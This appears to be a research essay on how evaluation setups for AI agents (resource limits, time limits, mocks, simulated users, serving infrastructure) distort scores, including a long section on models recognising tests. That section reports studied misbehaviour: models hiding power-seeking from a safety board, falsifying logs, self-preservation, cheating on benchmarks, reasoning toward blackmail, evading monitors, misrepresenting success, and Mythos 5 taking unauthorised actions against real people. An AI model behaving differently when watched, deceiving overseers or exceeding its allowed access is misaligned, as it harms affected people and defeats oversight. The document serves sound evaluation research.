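Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks, such as compiling old software or fitting a statistical model. Version 2.0 recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. In February 2026, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6 percent of tasks in Anthropic's runs were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

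The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. Container software has one setting for how much memory it reserves for a container and another for the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so the software shut down any container that exceeded it even for a moment. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers exceed it briefly.

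Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. The table gives the results for three of these settings.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8 percent | (baseline) |
| Up to three times the specification | 2.1 percent | No significant difference |
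| No limit | 0.5 percent | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the specification, extra memory mainly prevents spurious crashes. Preventing them barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely raised the score by almost 4 more points, while errors fell by only 1.6. Avoided crashes could therefore explain less than half of that gain, even if every one had become a success. The rest came from strategies that a tight limit rules out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

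In one task, for example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's standard library, which fits within the limit. The memory limit therefore determines which models' first approach works. Popek and Goldberg's definition of equivalence allows differences in timing and resources, but here those differences change what the test measures.

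The 6-point gap is between the most extreme resource settings, and on only one benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, which need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by just 1.54 points. Scores also vary by chance: *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed. Chance is an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's gap (*p* < 0.01), but Anthropic has tested the effect rigorously only on its own models. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on leaderboards for such benchmarks unless the resource settings are known to match.

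### Time limits

Suppose a task needs 50 minutes of model time on the stack that serves users, and the benchmark allows 60 minutes. On a stack 1.5 times slower, the same work takes 75 minutes. When the limit arrives, the agent has done only 80 percent of it, and the evaluator records a failure on a task the model can do. More generally, an attempt finishes in time if

*s* × *m* + *w* ≤ *L*

where *m* is the model time on the native stack, *s* is the slowdown, *w* is the time the agent spends waiting for its commands to run, and *L* is the limit. If *w* is zero, the task in the example tolerates a slowdown of at most 60/50 = 1.2. If commands take 5 minutes, it tolerates only 1.1.

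The loss in score is hard to predict from the slowdown alone. If the model server is 1.5 times slower, and we ignore time spent on commands, tasks that natively take between 40 and 60 minutes will now exceed the 60-minute limit. Shorter tasks still finish, and longer ones would have failed anyway, so a benchmark with few tasks in that range would hardly be affected. Extending the limit to 90 minutes would let those tasks finish, but it would also allow extra time for commands, which a slow model server doesn't delay.

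*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit. The share ranged from 18 percent with Google's Gemini CLI scaffold to 68 percent with Claude Code. About 12 percent of timed-out attempts still passed, because the grader checks whatever files the agent has left. These figures exclude the roughly 27 percent of attempts in the original data that infrastructure errors had spoiled.

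Time limits can also make a scaffold look better than it is. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Smaller open-weight models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as the limit grew, but levelled off well short of a full score.

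Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits with Anthropic's method. Its maintainers first ran the tasks with far more resources than they were likely to need, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has a limit of 8 hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The task in the example above would still finish on a stack nine times slower. Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

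The generous limit makes the third premise nearly true for this benchmark, but the score no longer reflects speed, which a customer may care about. The maintainers now treat resource limits as part of the test, so any change to the limits requires a new major version, and evaluators have to run their models again. If only the grading changes, evaluators can regrade the old attempts.

### Faults in the tasks themselves

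A sandbox can also misjudge an agent that has enough time and memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted checks and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had more than one:

- **Mismatch between instructions and tests (16 tasks):** One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention.
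- **Drift (12 tasks):** A package, website or online service that the task relied on had changed since the release.
- **Environment problems (8 tasks):** The memory, time or other resources were too tight for even a correct solution to run reliably.

The repaired version, 2.1, raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, and a few tasks account for most of the change. The success rate on one, which asks for a single file that works as both C and Python, rose from 5 to 80 percent once the test accepted valid solutions. Some repairs lowered scores, as on a typesetting task where the success rate fell from 53 to 37 percent because the old environment had let wrong answers pass.

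The repairs hardly changed the rankings. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The faulty version was good enough to show which of two very different models is better, but it gave a poor estimate of how many tasks a model can do. Most of the tasks that needed repair were hard, so the weakest agents, which rarely solved hard tasks, gained nothing from the repairs.

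Faults can also depend on the scaffold. Buchanan and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Z.ai, which made the tasks run properly under Claude Code. One fix was to install a small set of system tools whose absence had crashed the agent. Z.ai reported that changes to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 percent.

### A world that waits for the agent

Slow stacks and tight limits lower scores, but a sandbox can also raise them by pausing while the model thinks. Three recent benchmarks measure this effect by running the same tasks with and without the pause.

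*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with messages, email and a calendar. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and has to order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) contains 100 small games, such as entering a code on a keyboard that rotates on the screen. *RoboClock* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 60 tasks for a simulated robot, including pressing an emergency stop within seconds of a warning.

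| Benchmark | Agent | Success if the world waits | Success if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, timed tasks | GPT-5, high effort | 34.4 percent | 0.0 percent |
| Gaia2, timed tasks | Claude 4 Sonnet | 26.7 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Gym-Anything-RT | GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 75.0 percent | 9.0 percent |
| RoboClock, easy level | Best result from a vision-language model | 19.0 percent | 8.2 percent |

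The deadlines in these tasks come from the world, not the evaluator, so extending a time limit wouldn't help. When Aggarwal and Welleck slowed the games to one sixty-fourth of normal speed, GPT-6 Astra solved 57 percent of them. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high increased its score from 58 to 66 percent on versions that didn't require quick reactions, but only from 8 to 9 percent on the live games. It did much better, at 31 percent, when it could write programs to watch the screen and click for it.

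All the results in the table come from tasks designed around time pressure, so the gaps are larger than one should expect for programming or office work. The live scores also depend on the serving stack used, and a faster one could raise them without changing the model.

An evaluator might correct for this by adapting Zhao and colleagues' method. They freeze the simulated scene while the model computes, measure how long that takes, and then move the scene forward by that amount before the robot acts. An evaluator with a slow server could in principle move the scene forward by the deployed stack's response time instead. In the earlier example, the agent would then use 50 minutes of its limit instead of 75.

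### The network and the tools

In robotics, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between a robot's performance in a simulator and in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies the term to AI agents and divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the world responds, and how the evaluator rewards the outcome. Network access affects the first three, since an agent without it can't look anything up, install packages or use online services.

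Agents can score higher on public programming benchmarks with open internet access than in a sealed sandbox, because the answers are often online. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found that in 63 percent of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the project's later history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

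A programmer with a new bug can search the internet but won't find a published fix, so the sealed sandbox was the more realistic test in that respect. Some of the drop may still come from losing legitimate help, such as documentation, because Cursor reports only the combined effect of both restrictions.

Evaluators also replace real tools with imitations, or mocks. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) uses mocks because live business tools limit the number of requests, often have no separate test version, and could let an agent alter real customers' data. Its 281 tools have the same interface as the real ones, but a language model generates their responses to suit each scenario.

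Mocks can be least realistic when something goes wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools, half of them failures. Each simulated tool starts from the same state as the real one did, as in the differential testing of emulators. Simulators built from documentation alone returned generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. An agent might use such a code to find and correct its mistake, so a generic message could make recovery harder than it would be with the real tool. Artificial responses may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

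Mocks can also be unrealistic because they never fail. *WAREX* (2025) points out that web benchmarks usually assume a stable network and websites that work perfectly. It routes traffic between the agent and the sites through a program that adds common faults, so evaluators can test an agent's recovery without rewriting the benchmark.

### Simulated and real websites

*WebChoreArena* (2025) tests agents on tedious chores on simulated websites and compares their scores with those on 70 chores on real websites. GPT-5 scored 48.3 percent on the simulated sites and 31.4 percent on the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 and 24.3 percent. GPT-4o scored higher on the real sites, with 5.7 percent compared with 3.4, but the higher score amounts to only four successful tasks. The models ranked in the same order in both settings.

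The two sets of chores were different, so the real ones may have been harder. Many real websites also block automated visitors, which lowers the score without measuring the model's skill, although a block would also stop a customer's agent. *ClawBench* (2026), with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, also reports much lower scores than those on established sandbox benchmarks, but again the tasks differ along with the setting. Both results suggest that tests on simulated websites overstate how well strong agents perform on real ones, but neither isolates the size of the effect.

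### Simulated users

The best-controlled comparisons concern simulated customers. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests about flights or shop orders, and a second language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second model with 451 people and kept the agent, GPT-5.2, and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models as the customer, up to 77.8 percent.

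Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. They tend to give all their details at once, while a person might start with little more than a first name and a vague request. Playing the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and it almost never wrote a short message. Simulated customers were also less likely to blame the agent.

Four models specially trained to imitate people gave success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. A simulator can therefore come closer to the human success rate without being more realistic. Fixing the behaviour with a prompt isn't simple either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell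 from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

A second study found a smaller and less consistent bias. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels defined by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer, so the average success rate with that customer was 50 percent by design. With American participants it was 45.2 percent.

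The average hides larger errors. Seshadri and colleagues measure them with

*E* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. For the American participants, *E* was 15.1 points. On tasks that the agent had never completed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent. Part of this may be chance, since five simulated runs decided each task's level. A task that failed all five through bad luck would probably do better with any new customer.

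The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The Standard American English figure almost equals the simulated average because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others, but *E* for that group was still 11.7 points. The agent's score also varied with the model simulating the customer, from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5 on the full set of 115 shop tasks.

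The definition of success can also be unrealistic. τ-bench mainly checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from known faults in τ-bench's tasks, and a customer can't always see whether the agent changed the right record. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold.

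## Models that notice they are being tested

The fourth premise of the argument from emulation is that the model won't recognise the test and behave differently because of it. If it does, an evaluator could get a misleading score even with the right chat template, ample memory and realistic customers.

Ordinary programs also sometimes check whether they are running under a translation layer or in a virtual machine. Developers have legitimate uses for Apple's Rosetta flag, which indicates whether a program is being translated, since users may choose the translated version of an application to keep old plug-ins working. Security researchers often run suspicious software in a virtual machine to watch what it does, so malware that detects the virtual machine can stay inactive and look harmless.

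### Running a program correctly without being detectable

*Compatibility Is Not Transparency* (Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues, 2007) separates two properties of a virtual machine. A virtual machine is compatible if it runs software correctly, and transparent if a program can't distinguish it from real hardware, even when the program's author is determined to detect the difference. Customers pay for compatibility and speed, so developers don't remove differences that ordinary software ignores.

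Some of these differences are visible without measurement. VMware's virtual machines always imitated the same Intel chipset from the 1990s, so a program could find two much newer AMD processors apparently installed on an old Intel motherboard. Other differences have to be measured. The supervising program uses part of the processor's small store of recent memory addresses, and Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a tool that detects the missing space. A program can also compare the speed of an instruction that makes the supervising program intervene with the speed of one that doesn't. Popek and Goldberg's definition of equivalence exempts timing and resources, so a virtual machine can satisfy it and still be easy to detect.

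A virtual machine could slow the program's clock to hide its own delays, but it would have to keep the time each operation takes in proportion to the others. Simulators that reproduce each processor cycle ran about 25,000 times slower than real hardware. A program with a network connection could still compare its clock with one outside. Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that transparency was infeasible. They also thought defenders had little to fear, because companies were moving their real work to virtual machines, and malware that avoided virtual machines would miss many valuable targets.

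A language model without tools can't time instructions because it receives only tokens, but an agent with a command line can examine its machine much as a program can. Both can judge whether a task resembles something a person would really ask, which an Intel program can't do.

### Detecting a test, saying so, and acting on it

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to Needham and colleagues (2025). The term can refer to a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, its written remarks about being in a test, or a change in its behaviour, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

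Heidari and colleagues compared detection with written remarks in six open-weight models. To measure detection, they used activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues (2025), with one prompt in each pair suggesting a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each layer, they calculated the average difference:

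*v* = (1/16) Σᵢ (*a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*x*ᵢ⁻))

Here *a*(*x*) stands for the activations at the last token of prompt *x*, *x*ᵢ⁺ is the prompt that suggests a real user, and *x*ᵢ⁻ is the one that suggests an evaluator. The further a new prompt's activations point along *v*, the more the prompt resembles ordinary use.

They tried this on real conversations and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. At the best layer of every model, a randomly chosen conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Random directions did not separate the two sets this way. The two sets also differ in style and subject, so the scores may partly reflect those differences.

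The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses. Prompts with more test-like activations did not reliably draw more of these remarks, and the correlation never reached 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test side during generation, the models mentioned tests more often. The internal signal can therefore affect what a model writes, though a transcript without such remarks doesn't show that the signal is absent.

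Larger models can also treat a situation as a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words. Anthropic used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases of this. Written remarks may also become less useful for detecting this as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

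A model's remarks about being tested can also change independently of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) follows the o3 model through capability training, before any safety training. On alignment tests (checks of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. In one of these tests, the model could give a safety board false answers to hide that it was seeking power. During training it reasoned more about who might be checking, but its rate of misconduct did not change significantly overall.

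In another test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2 percent at the end of that stage to 0.7 percent in the released model. Reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about grading.

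### Does awareness improve behaviour?

Some developers and evaluators already discard results because a model noticed the test. Anthropic withheld full results on scenarios meant to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of another frontier model for a similar reason. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it was in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

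These decisions are cautious, but they rest on how often a model noticed the test, not on how much its behaviour changed. Anthropic's later measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 comes closer to capturing that change. Investigators with access to the model's internals look for transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A transcript counts towards the figure whether awareness made the model more careful or more reckless.

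It is more informative to raise or lower a model's awareness and measure what happens. The table gives three such comparisons.

| Model | Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | Awareness raised through its activations | Self-preservation | 56.7 percent | 39.9 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One line about a benchmark added to the prompt | Cheating | 57 percent | 53 percent |
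| Claude Fable 5.2 | The same line added | Cheating | 34 percent | 7 percent |

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the source of the Nemotron result, also found that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested left its self-preservation rate nearly unchanged. This is weak evidence that awareness had not been lowering the rate in the ordinary test, because words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8 percent of the model's ordinary responses, so there was little to suppress. By contrast, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

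The Claude results come from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. peralice used a task that tempts the model to take a dishonest shortcut and added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice tried only one environment and calls the work very tentative.

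That line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may matter more than revealing that it is a benchmark. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested agents on long tasks with warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large one. Its success rate moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

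Hsu and Arnesen also compared these tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models behaved less safely in the tests. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the rate of misconduct in real use must be higher than the rate measured in a test.

A model that notices it is being tested may mistake a moral dilemma for a puzzle. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a finding by Google DeepMind researchers that Google's Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised that a scenario was artificial. Gemini acted unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one case it reasoned that blackmail was the solution.

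#### A model that mistook real people for part of the test

A mistake in the other direction caused a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, as was then standard in its cyber tests, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

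*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasoned that nothing was real. This seems right, because the model may wrongly reach the same conclusion in actual use. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model recognised the test, since it may have behaved well only for that reason.

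### Tests built from real conversations

Hand-written tests can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out. One remedy is to take the prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and remove identifying information.
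2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Count how often the responses show each kind of misbehaviour, and use those rates as a forecast for the new model after release.

To measure detection, researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts from the model and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also counted how often GPT-5.2 had written in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test.

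| Source of the transcripts | Copy of the model called it a test | Model wrote that it was in an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38 percent | 0.018 percent |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 percent | 0.007 percent |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 percent | 26.80 percent |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 percent | 1.20 percent |
| SWE-bench | 100 percent | 0 percent |

Tests built from real conversations were therefore about as hard to recognise as real use. When asked, the copy recognised every test for cheating, but the original model mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2 percent of them. Because the copy was answering a direct question, its figures show that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test, but they don't show that it does so while working.

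The real conversations that the copy mistook for tests mostly came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If one conversation in a thousand were a test, about 98 percent of the conversations it flagged would be real. A model that acted on every such suspicion would treat many real users as evaluators, much as malware that avoids virtual machines misses real targets that run on them.

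#### How good the forecasts were

Whether a model recognises a test matters only because it can affect how well the test forecasts the model's behaviour, and the simulation's forecasts were mixed. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of a comparable kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

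The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own real conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in actual use. Most of the largest errors remained, so a change in what users asked could not explain them. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the sampling pipeline and the one in production, which they have since corrected.

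This is good evidence for testing on the deployed stack, but for a reason unrelated to test awareness. The simulation looked as natural as real use, yet it gave a figure 21 times too low. Without the mismatch between the two environments, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model mistook the simulated runs for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge did so 11.6 percent of the time. OpenAI later ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation,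 where GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside evaluators don't have a developer's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. With either source, a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million.

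An evaluator can also study actual use, where there is no artificial test for the model to notice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2 percent of them and misrepresenting their success in about another 2 percent. But such a study can begin only after people have started using the model, which is too late to help decide whether to release it.

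### Which layers give a test away

Most of the clues in these studies come from the task and the sandbox. The table groups them by layer and indicates whether a run on the deployed stack would remove them.

| Layer | Reported clue | Removed by the deployed stack? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Exam-style questions, requests for a file named solution.py, contrived dilemmas | No |
| Sandbox | Signs of a grading script, unrealistic tool responses | Only if the agent works with real files and services |
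| Inference engine and chip | None | Nothing reported to remove |

A scaffold could also reveal a test, because the model reads the scaffold's prompts and tool descriptions. Running the agent in the product's own scaffold would remove those clues.

Moving a contrived blackmail scenario to the developer's own servers would leave the most obvious clue that it is a test, which is the scenario itself. Simulated chats also seem able to pass as real without the production pipeline, since OpenAI's simulation did not use it and its transcripts were no easier to recognise as tests than real ones. Matching the chips and engine is therefore a poor way to reduce evaluation awareness, though it may be needed to get the right numbers.

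Researchers may find clues in the text because that is where they look. Engines round differently, which changes the model's activations, and a judge that reads only the transcript would miss any effect this had on the model's recognition of a test. Research has shown that someone can deliberately make a model behave differently on different platforms, so an evaluator who distrusts a model's supplier has good reason to include some runs on the stack that users will have. But none of these studies reports a model that learned to recognise tests from its engine or chip without anyone intending it.

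The objection is more convincing for agents. Garfinkel and colleagues observed that an exact imitation of one component makes the inexact ones easier to spot, and the same may be true of tests. Even when the task comes from a real user, a crude scaffold or an implausible error message may still reveal the test. The surest way to remove every clue would be to give the agent real work on the deployed stack, with real files and services. But Williams and colleagues warn that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. In the UK institute's test, the open internet connection made the environment more realistic but also let Mythos 5 reach real people.

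## Why the deployed stack is not one fixed thing

The fifth premise behind the advice to test only the deployed stack is that an evaluator who accepts the cost and risk of doing so can find that stack and assume it will be the same next month. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when this premise failed for Claude. Open-weight models add another problem, because many companies run them, and on different makes of chip.

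### Claude on three kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, each of which needs its own optimisations. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company has "strict equivalence standards", meaning customers should get answers of the same quality whichever chip produces them. Anthropic doesn't say how large a difference these standards allow.

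In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults broke this equivalence. Anthropic explained them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

#### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in 1 million tokens. From 5 August, its routing software sent about 0.8 percent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to these servers by mistake, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests between servers, which increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

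Because the routing was "sticky", follow-ups to a misrouted request usually went to the same wrong server. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. One agent might have spent nearly all of a fifty-turn task on the wrong server, while another never reached it. On an agent benchmark, the fault would probably have ruined a few whole attempts and left the rest unaffected.

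Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice to customers, described the fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began. The notice called it resolved, but the fix didn't reach all of Bedrock until 18 September.

#### Corrupted output on TPUs

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

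#### How the likeliest token went missing

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. Claude's engine uses top-p sampling, which prevents nonsense by excluding very unlikely tokens. The engine ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a set total, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and picks at random from those. The most likely token should always be kept.

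In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Claude computes its probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that handles them works in 32 bits. Google's compiler, which turns the program into TPU instructions, can save time by leaving a number in 32 bits where the program asks for 16. It did this for some operations but not others.

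A simplified example shows how that can lose a token. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.603, which BF16 rounds to about 0.6016. One operation, working in 32 bits, finds that the highest probability is 0.603. The next operation keeps only tokens that reach the highest probability, but it reads the 16-bit value. Since 0.6016 is less than 0.603, it drops the one token it should keep. Each number is correct at its own precision, and the error comes only from comparing them.

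Anthropic added a workaround at the time. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. Claude is spread over dozens of chips, which makes an exact ranking of all the tokens slow, so the TPU software used a method called approximate top-k. This method is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but at certain batch sizes and with certain models, it returned completely wrong results.

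The bug was hard to catch because it depended on unrelated things, such as which operations ran just before or whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company has since switched to exact ranking and does more of this step in 32 bits, which is slightly less efficient.

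#### Three services, three different results

The faults were very unevenly spread between the places where customers could use Claude.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | 0.18 percent at the peak | Under 0.0004 percent |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, for four to nine days | None | None |
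| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | None | None |

Misrouting peaked at a rate almost ninety times as high on Anthropic's own service as on Bedrock. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI at the end of August would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. That result would have been correct for Vertex AI's customers but too favourable for Anthropic's, even though both groups were using the same model on real deployed stacks.

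### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and tries the change on a small group of servers. These checks missed the three faults. One reason the company gives, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), is that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that checks only the final answer will not detect a stray word or a wasted step if the model still answers correctly.

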